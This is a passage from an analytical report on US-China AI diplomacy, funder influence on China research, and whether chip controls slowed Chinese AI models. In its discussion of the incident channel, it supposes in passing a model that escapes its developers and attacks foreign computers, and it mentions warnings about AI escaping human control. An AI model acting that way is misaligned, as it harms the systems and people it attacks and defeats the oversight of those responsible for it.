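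Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, the advocate of chip controls, co-led the American side, so support for controls and willingness to talk have gone together for some time. In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

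That statement was the first substantive understanding on AI between the two leaders, though they probably gave up little by making it, since neither country was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. By then the Track 2 participants had been discussing AI and security for five years. Their discussions may have helped bring about the agreement, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

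Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of official talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The summit was mostly about other things. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology.

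The talks then moved into economic diplomacy. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI during trade consultations.

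Xi visited Washington later that week. Afterwards the governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

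The White House announced the dialogue as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides have agreed to discuss machines cleverer than people.

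In October the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, which has links to the state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two governments use their November session to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen to a country that fails to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left the specifics for later. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could experiment with cooperation if the federal government moved slowly.

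Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the warning channel and what would happen after an alert.

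Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is uncertain because Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations. The second wording would exclude a drone choosing a single target. Either version goes further than the nuclear statement of 2024, but definitions matter a great deal, as they did for the ban on autonomous weapons that China supported at the United Nations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

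As of early December, the United States and China have an agreed dialogue, an incident channel without published rules and a broad understanding about military AI. On 24 November Caixin still described the dialogue's next session as due that month. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Beijing wants from cooperation

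Sceptics can accept that Yao and Xue are sincere and still distrust the government that sends them abroad. The government might value talks on safety for other reasons. A shared standard could make censorship look more respectable, since Chinese safety tests also check for political obedience. A seat at international summits brings status, which Singer and colleagues themselves consider the main reason for official support of CnAISDA. Talks might also persuade the United States to relax its chip controls.

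The events of 2026 count against the last suspicion. China agreed to the incident channel even though Washington kept chip controls out of its proposal. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Xi met Trump and, according to Bessent, reached the understanding on military AI. Beijing may still hope to exchange cooperation for chips, but it has not made relief from the controls a condition for talking.

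Negotiators can manage the censorship problem if they stick to specific tests. American and Chinese engineers could compare ways to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, without discussing its answers about the Party. The two sides would need to agree on what "safe AI" covers before they could safely sign a general standard for it.

A government that joins an alert system for status can still send useful alerts. Its motives would matter more if cooperation required a sacrifice, for example if a safety rule meant delaying a Chinese model that was about to overtake an American one. There is little sign that Beijing would make such a sacrifice. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism about AI among Chinese policymakers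 and the public. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Chinese leaders loosen controls when they feel technologically weak, a widening American lead would also make them less interested in safety rules.

The same objection applies to Washington, however. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two governments that both put progress first can still agree on measures that hardly slow them down, such as the incident channel. A joint slowdown would need much stronger motives on both sides.

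### Who could deliver, and who could check

CnAISDA cannot give companies orders. Singer and colleagues reply that its influence will come through its members. China's earlier rule-making gives this some support, since CAICT does much of the technical work behind AI regulation and Xue advises the State Council. But the passage on long-term risks was dropped from the national standard, which shows that such ideas can also be dropped before they reach a binding text.

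The official talks have raised another doubt about CnAISDA's importance. Singer and colleagues described its main function as representing China abroad, yet the alert system came out of meetings between Bessent and China's trade negotiators. CnAISDA's experts may well advise the Chinese delegation. But if the economic officials keep control of the subject, a foreign government that has built ties only with scientists at Tsinghua will not know the officials it has to negotiate with.

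Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI models are harder to track because a laboratory can copy one in minutes and train another in a data centre that looks like any other. Neither government can easily check whether a human approved the other's military decisions. Sheehan avoids much of this difficulty by proposing cooperation that doesn't require trust. If American scientists gave China a tool that made models easier to control, the United States would benefit from its use and lose little if China ignored it.

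Even this has risks, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain clues about how to build one, and methods for controlling a model can make it more useful to an army. IAPS warned that some forms of engagement might do more harm than good, and said its list was not a blanket approval of work with the institutions on it.

An incident channel depends on honest reporting, which would sometimes be in a government's own interest. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking American computers, Beijing would want Washington to know that it had not ordered the attack. It would have less reason to report a failure that nobody abroad had noticed, or one in a secret military project. Unreported failures would be hard to detect, which may be why 玉渊谭天 wanted consequences for countries that fail to report.

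Former American officials told Chow that talks are also useful because they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This benefit does not depend on Chinese promises, though Chinese officials will learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings.

Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries already have organisations that test models, and each side could ask to see the other's test reports. A government could falsify a report, but its scientists would have to defend it to colleagues who run similar tests.

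## The view that funders and industry have shaped the field

Critics of the field ask why Washington is more receptive to some accounts of China than others. Some blame technology companies that profit from fear of China, while others blame a philanthropic network that has paid for much of the research. Some American conservatives make the opposite complaint, that people who meet Chinese experts or want to slow AI down are helping Beijing.

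People who make these accusations can easily confuse funding, agreement and control. A research centre may take money from a donor with a stake in its findings, and may agree with that donor, without the donor having decided any of the findings. Grant records can show funding and published work can show agreement, but proving control requires stronger evidence, such as an instruction from the donor or a conclusion that changed after a complaint.

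### Companies that gain from a race

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to promote policies it wanted. Liu set out much of the argument in an article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article covers three periods and compares what executives and lobbyists said in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings with what they stood to gain.

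In 2017, the year China published its national AI plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies used similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

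Under Joe Biden, the argument shifted to AGI and the belief that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars of new computing and energy capacity. He then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Also in 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

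The third period began with Donald Trump's return to office. The day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the administration's AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

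The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had made a similar case in 2023. Its evidence is useful because much of it has little to do with AI. A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as an answer to whether Facebook should be broken up. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed in a paper that four competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. A company that uses the Chinese threat to defend its market share, data collection and copyright position probably values the argument partly because it serves the company's interests.

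By 2025, the AI Now Institute thought that the companies, which had first used the race to resist regulation, were also using it to win subsidies, public investment and government contracts.

Industry had opportunities to make its case. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and participants described other approaches to regulation as anything from unworkable to anti-American. But the hearings covered AI in general, including journalism and election deepfakes, so they are better evidence of industry's access to senators than of what senators came to believe about China.

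It is harder to show that the argument worked. An interviewee told Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a restrained foreign policy, that groups such as the Meta-funded American Edge Project would not keep using the argument if it failed, but this shows only that they think it works. The AI Now Institute itself records a case in which it failed, when Biden signed an order in July 2021 declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American monopolies.

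### Did industry invent the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways remained one. He reasoned that a race needs more than one participant, and that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story was in the West.

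*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) complicates this view by quoting competitive language from Beijing. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The quotation does not mention AGI or permanent dominance, so it does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim. The paper also quotes American senators of both parties at a May 2025 hearing where Altman was a witness. The Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Politicians who already distrusted China did not need Altman to tell them this.

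Companies also disagree about what winning the race requires. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the best chips but wanted to spread American technology abroad. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the controls closed off a huge market for Nvidia and Oracle. Companies can therefore use the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies. Because they cannot all get the policies they want, industry as a whole is unlikely to have dictated American policy. Washington has not raced consistently either, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the decision to let Nvidia ship some H200 chips to China.

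For a broader view, He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications that had appeared by 2024, along with major policy documents. They traced the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. Writers who accept the phrase point out that AI has both civilian and military uses, that it spreads more easily than missiles and that both countries are investing in military AI. He and Heeks sorted the objections into three groups:

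- The threat is exaggerated. Critics compare it to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist.
- The story serves large technology companies, which want less regulation and more public money.
- The story does harm. It can push both countries towards military uses of AI, make research cooperation harder and feed suspicion of Chinese-American scientists.

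The review also found that the Chinese government presents AI as a matter of national security, partly to mobilise local officials, companies and scholars. Some of the critics He and Heeks reviewed accept that many people who promote the cold war story believe it. The review's search probably favoured critics, because someone who thinks the rivalry is real can write about it without calling it an "AI cold war". The number of objections therefore does not show how many experts share them.

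The most awkward item for the research centres is a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, published after the 2017 plan, in which CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen compared the technological contest with the space race. The article links a leading think tank to paid promotion of the race narrative, but it doesn't show that a sponsor changed the findings of CSIS's China specialists. Much of the evidence against that narrative comes from the field itself. Transformer relies on Matt Sheehan, Kyle Chan, Graham Webster and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI to explain what China is doing, and CSET's estimate of Chinese research spending weakened a popular argument for spending more in the United States.

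### The Open Philanthropy network

The second accusation became prominent in October 2023, when Politico investigated the people Open Philanthropy was paying to work on AI policy. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI, and each of his three main allies had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

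The critics Politico cited mainly worried that these fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes at the expense of rules that would constrain companies now. The AI Now Institute later argued that philanthropic interest in existential risk had tied government more closely to industry, because most safety work was voluntary and company-led. Both complaints concern domestic regulation, so applying them to research on China requires further argument.

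*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article in the conservative newspaper the Washington Examiner, examined the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks and received its first money from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many also support chip controls on China.

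Horizon's profiles showed that one fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for top AI chips after hosting a Horizon fellow, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

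Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their beliefs and lets the host office direct their work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. This makes a coordinated campaign less likely, but a programme whose fellows hold varied opinions can still increase the number of staff who consider advanced AI an urgent problem.

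In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government records it had obtained under freedom of information law, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The records showed that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, hired his former CSET colleague Ben Buchanan while working in the White House. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

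Some of the links between Moskovitz's investment and American policy are weak. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time in government. Buchanan told the paper that he had broken no legal or ethical rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He also said that he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The Examiner acknowledged that these ties do not show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

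The paper also pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them. A donor can therefore have a large effect without controlling anyone. If two analysts hold different views and only one gets a grant, that analyst can hire staff, publish more and meet more officials. Policymakers will then hear from that analyst far more often, even though neither has changed their mind.

Senator Cruz wrote to RAND, which Matheny now runs, to ask about its part in Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND the previous year, and reported that all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress appeared in the order. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. The letter also accused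 RAND of supporting the censorship of social media, so it is a poor guide to how much the grants affected RAND's research on China.

### One outlook or several?

Open Philanthropy's grantees differ in what they say about China, which suggests that its funding has not bought agreement. In an exchange recorded by CSET, Helen Toner, who runs the centre, told Senator Josh Hawley that if the United States and China raced to build AI, the winner would currently be the AI. She added that she wanted the American industry to stay ahead. William Hannas's group at CSET gives more weight to Chinese work on AGI than many other specialists do. The original grant to CSET was partly a response to the fear that security officials would pursue technological superiority too single-mindedly.

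The network also funds some of its critics, which a funder trying to enforce one view of China would be unlikely to do. Transformer's article names CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy as part of a cluster that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It then discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, edits Transformer.

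Funding could also shape the field more subtly, by influencing which questions researchers study. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, CNAS and IAPS to address "potential risks from advanced AI". Its grantees can disagree about chip controls and still devote most of their attention to the most powerful models, because that is the problem the funder wants to solve. The critics at Transformer share this interest. A researcher studying how quickly Chinese clinics are adopting cheap software has fewer places to apply for funding.

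The European centres' greater interest in trade and standards fits the idea that funders influence what centres study, but the different needs of European officials could explain it equally well. CSET's work is also varied, and its study of Chinese military contracts would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

Like Open Philanthropy, Eric Schmidt is a rich donor with contacts in government. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) highlighted a Politico report that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt, who had invested heavily in AI, chaired the government commission that recommended more money for military AI, then founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. Some of the literature that He and Heeks reviewed accuses him of warning Washington about China while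 looking for investment opportunities there.

The independence of AI research may become harder to protect. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well. TNW reported a projection of about $37 billion a year in new philanthropy, much of it from shares in the two leading laboratories whose systems the recipients examine. This would affect specialists on China directly, because Anthropic's case for chip controls is stronger when a close Chinese competitor looks more dangerous, and some of the people assessing that competitor could be paid with money from Anthropic shares.

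### Accusations of helping Beijing

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol on the danger that AI might escape human control. The speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders called for cooperation between the United States and China.

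The criticism began before the event. Fox News reported that Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and noted that Xue chairs an expert committee backed by China's science ministry. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign against American data centres and that politicians such as Sanders were "walking right into it". Meta funds his organisation and is one of the companies that, according to the first accusation, pay for the race narrative.

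Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down as well (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Bessent, one of the officials in charge of the talks, said in a speech that the Chinese were willing to talk because the United States was ahead (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Talking to Chinese experts about AI safety cannot in itself be a sign of disloyalty if the administration does it too, though Bessent can consistently support talks between governments and object to a senator holding his own.

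Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, made a more detailed accusation for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He cited an OpenAI report that one group of accounts originating in China had used its models to write social media posts claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Another group had used them to criticise American tariffs and had asked the model to leave Xi out. Rosen concluded that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, were giving Beijing "unwitting assistance". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* similarly claimed that China appeared to be stirring up opposition to data centres.

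The OpenAI report is good evidence that someone in China tried to influence the debate, but the attempt seems to have failed. OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts that published them. This finding is more credible because OpenAI builds data centres and would benefit if people blamed China for opposition to them. The posts also exploited a worry that Americans already had. Rosen concedes, with the word "unwitting", that the politicians were not working with Beijing. He does not show that China paid them, gave them instructions or changed their views, and he does not accuse the research centres of anything.

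A better reason for caution about contacts with Chinese experts is that both sides may have reasons to avoid criticising Beijing. Xue and Zeng hold posts in state-backed institutions, so they may be unable to criticise Chinese policy in public, and Beijing benefits when foreigners hear about China's concern for safety from respected scientists. Western researchers have an incentive to be tactful because they need visas and interviews, and a centre can lose this access, as the sanctions on MERICS show. None of this proves that Carnegie or Brookings has softened a finding, and a researcher with no Chinese contacts may make worse mistakes. But readers should know when an analyst's evidence depends on access that Beijing can withdraw.

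Hostility to such contacts can also weaken the Chinese experts whom Americans most want to succeed. Samm Sacks of New America attended a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

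### What the centres disclose

All the main centres depend on donors who care what the research concludes. The table gives examples of companies, defence interests and governments that fund research or advocacy on AI and China.

| Donor | Recipient | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CSET | Sells chips that export controls restrict |
| Leidos | CSET | Sells to the American armed forces |
| American government | RAND | Makes the policies that RAND studies |
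| British Foreign Office | MERICS | Has to decide Britain's own policy on China |
| Dutch Foreign Ministry | China Knowledge Network | Helps to choose the research programme |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | CSET, CNAS, IAPS, RAND, Horizon | Concern about AI risk; investment in Anthropic |
| Meta | American Edge Project | Wants lighter regulation of AI |

These interests conflict. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while the Anthropic investment would gain from tighter controls on those sales. Nvidia's gift to CSET was also tiny, and a list of funders without amounts would make it look as important as a grant that paid for half the staff. Defence money does not always fund warnings about an AI race. The Austrian institute oiip worked with its country's defence ministry on a paper arguing that most countries can get good enough AI without building frontier models.

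CSET publishes its donors' names and the approximate size of their gifts. The German lobby register gives the same information for MERICS's public grants and sometimes lists the project funded. Knowing the project is more useful to someone reading a particular report, because a list of an organisation's donors doesn't show who paid for one study. The question of who paid for a particular study also arises at CNAS, which has a mixture of donors. Carnegie's China AI Initiative lists no funders on its team page, and the names of CSIS's AI centre and Brookings' China centre each identify only one donor.

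Transformer's disclosure is the easiest to use because it appears in the article, beside the sentence about Open Philanthropy. Readers can learn of the author's connection to the subject without looking for an annual report.

Donor lists also leave out researchers' other positions. While Matheny ran RAND, he served on the trust that oversees Anthropic and on Horizon's board. Tarun Chhabra's move from the White House to Anthropic is public, but someone who reads only his arguments for chip controls might not know which job he held when he made them.

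## Which readings of China have held up

An analyst whose funding raises questions can still be right. Some of the field's forecasts are now old enough to check, but few are easy to score, because most have no deadline and some concern policies that Washington later changed.

### Did chip controls hold China back?

Days after the United States announced its chip controls in October 2022, Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that US officials intended to keep the performance limits constant, so the gap would "grow over time as the world advances and China remains stuck behind". According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, losing American chips could put China's "entire future as an AI superpower in jeopardy".

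Allen's forecast concerned a policy that lasted only about a year in its original form. Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to stay legal. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts how Washington responded in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed and cutting the limit on processing power by two-thirds. In 2024 Washington also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Donald Trump's administration later allowed sales of some Nvidia chips again.

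Chinese factories did better than the policy's designers hoped. In 2022 SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. Allen wrote that the United States was trying to put that production line out of business. Eleven months later Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, which has finer circuits. SMIC had made the chip on older machines by printing each pattern in several passes.

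Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society opposes broad controls, but he concedes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the limits on chipmaking tools have held Chinese manufacturers back in the near term. He puts their products one to two generations behind the best Western ones. Because he is a critic of broad controls, his concession is good evidence that the limits on tools worked for a time.

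Critics of American chip controls were right that Chinese chip designers would gain customers. Allen quoted an estimate that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent of the market. But Beijing helped to bring this about. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Graylin, writing in 2026, cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that China had still bought no H200s. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore the result of its own government's choices rather than American controls.

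Smugglers have relieved the shortage a little. *Where the Chips Fall* mentions single orders worth more than $100 million, some of which included complete servers. Phenomenal World puts the black market at $1 billion, or about 1 per cent of the $98 billion that China was expected to spend on AI in 2025. The true figure is probably higher, since successful smuggling leaves few records.

The shortage is visible in how Chinese companies train their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot used about 4 trillion trillion calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The American company xAI used about 80 times as many for Grok 3, released nine months earlier. Yet Kimi scored higher on Epoch's index of general ability, by 145 to 139. It also outscored the original GPT-4, which scored 126 and took five times as much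 computing power to train. These estimates are rough and exclude the computing power companies use to run experiments and serve customers.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four months or more than 14. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had lagged by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

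The controls left China short of computing power, much as Allen expected, but the gap between the two countries' models did not grow. American companies still lead. On the index Raschka used, the best American model scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared it with American models on 35 tests, using Moonshot's own published results. Raschka looked for the first proprietary model to reach Kimi K3's score on a general index. The American and British governments tested the model's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Shen reported the scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

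| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 published tests | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 | Small |
| General index | Matched a score first reached 95 days earlier | About three months |
| Government hacking tests | 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models | Very large |

The general index suggests a modest American lead, and the government tests suggest a large one in hacking, the ability that many supporters of chip controls worry about most. Moonshot's tests alone would suggest that the controls had failed.

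All three measures have biases. Moonshot chose which tests to publish. Raschka could compare only released models, and he acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The government testers tested only one skill, in which Kimi K3 may be unusually weak. A difference in points can also seem more permanent than it is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

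Two well-known assessments disagreed in the same way that spring. In April, Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave the American lead as 2.7 per cent, even though American companies had received 23 times as much private investment. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind. The Decoder noted that the centre found a widening gap while an independent index showed a fairly constant one, and suspected the centre of a political agenda. The centre does belong to the government that sets the controls, but the two assessments could disagree without any bias, because a small difference in scores can take a laboratory months to make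 up.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train their models for public tests, even by accident, so the longer estimate is probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar problems.

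Old tests cause another problem. SemiAnalysis calculated that DeepSeek's V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. By then OpenAI had moved on to models that reason at length before they answer, and tests designed for the older kind of model could not fully measure that advance.

Forecasts based on one index are especially risky. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on a popular index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would disappear on 3 December. When he averaged 18 sets of tests, he found a steady gap of just under five months. Raschka's figure for the gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's files on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards, reaching about three months on 3 December. A measurement taken on the day of a Chinese release will therefore usually make China look closer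 than one taken a month later.

### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with free access to American chips, so both camps can explain the small gap. Supporters of controls can argue that the companies would otherwise have caught up or moved ahead, while critics can argue that scarcity forced them to become more efficient.

Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success counts against the controls whether or not it had banned chips. If it had none, it proved that good models don't depend on the best American hardware, and if it had some, the ban had failed. But this argument leaves out the powerful American chips that were legal. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to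 comply with the 2022 rules. A congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had also bought restricted chips through Singapore. We can't tell from either account how well DeepSeek would have done with Chinese chips alone, or what it could have built with as many chips as OpenAI.

Jin and colleagues looked for signs that the controls had changed Chinese behaviour. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The average rise was 0.143 copies per project per week, against 0.012 for American projects. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that save computing power. Both findings fit the critics' account. But the rise in copying is only one extra copy per project every seven weeks. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the first controls and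 gave developers everywhere a reason to work on language models.

Distillation from American models makes a verdict even harder to reach. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to it, the small gap is better evidence of how quickly they can learn from American releases than of what they could build on their own. Graylin doubts this explanation because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and he says that laboratories everywhere distil each other's models. China's share of papers shows that it has plenty of scientific talent, but not how much a particular model owes to American outputs, which only the model's developer knows.

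### "Years, not months"

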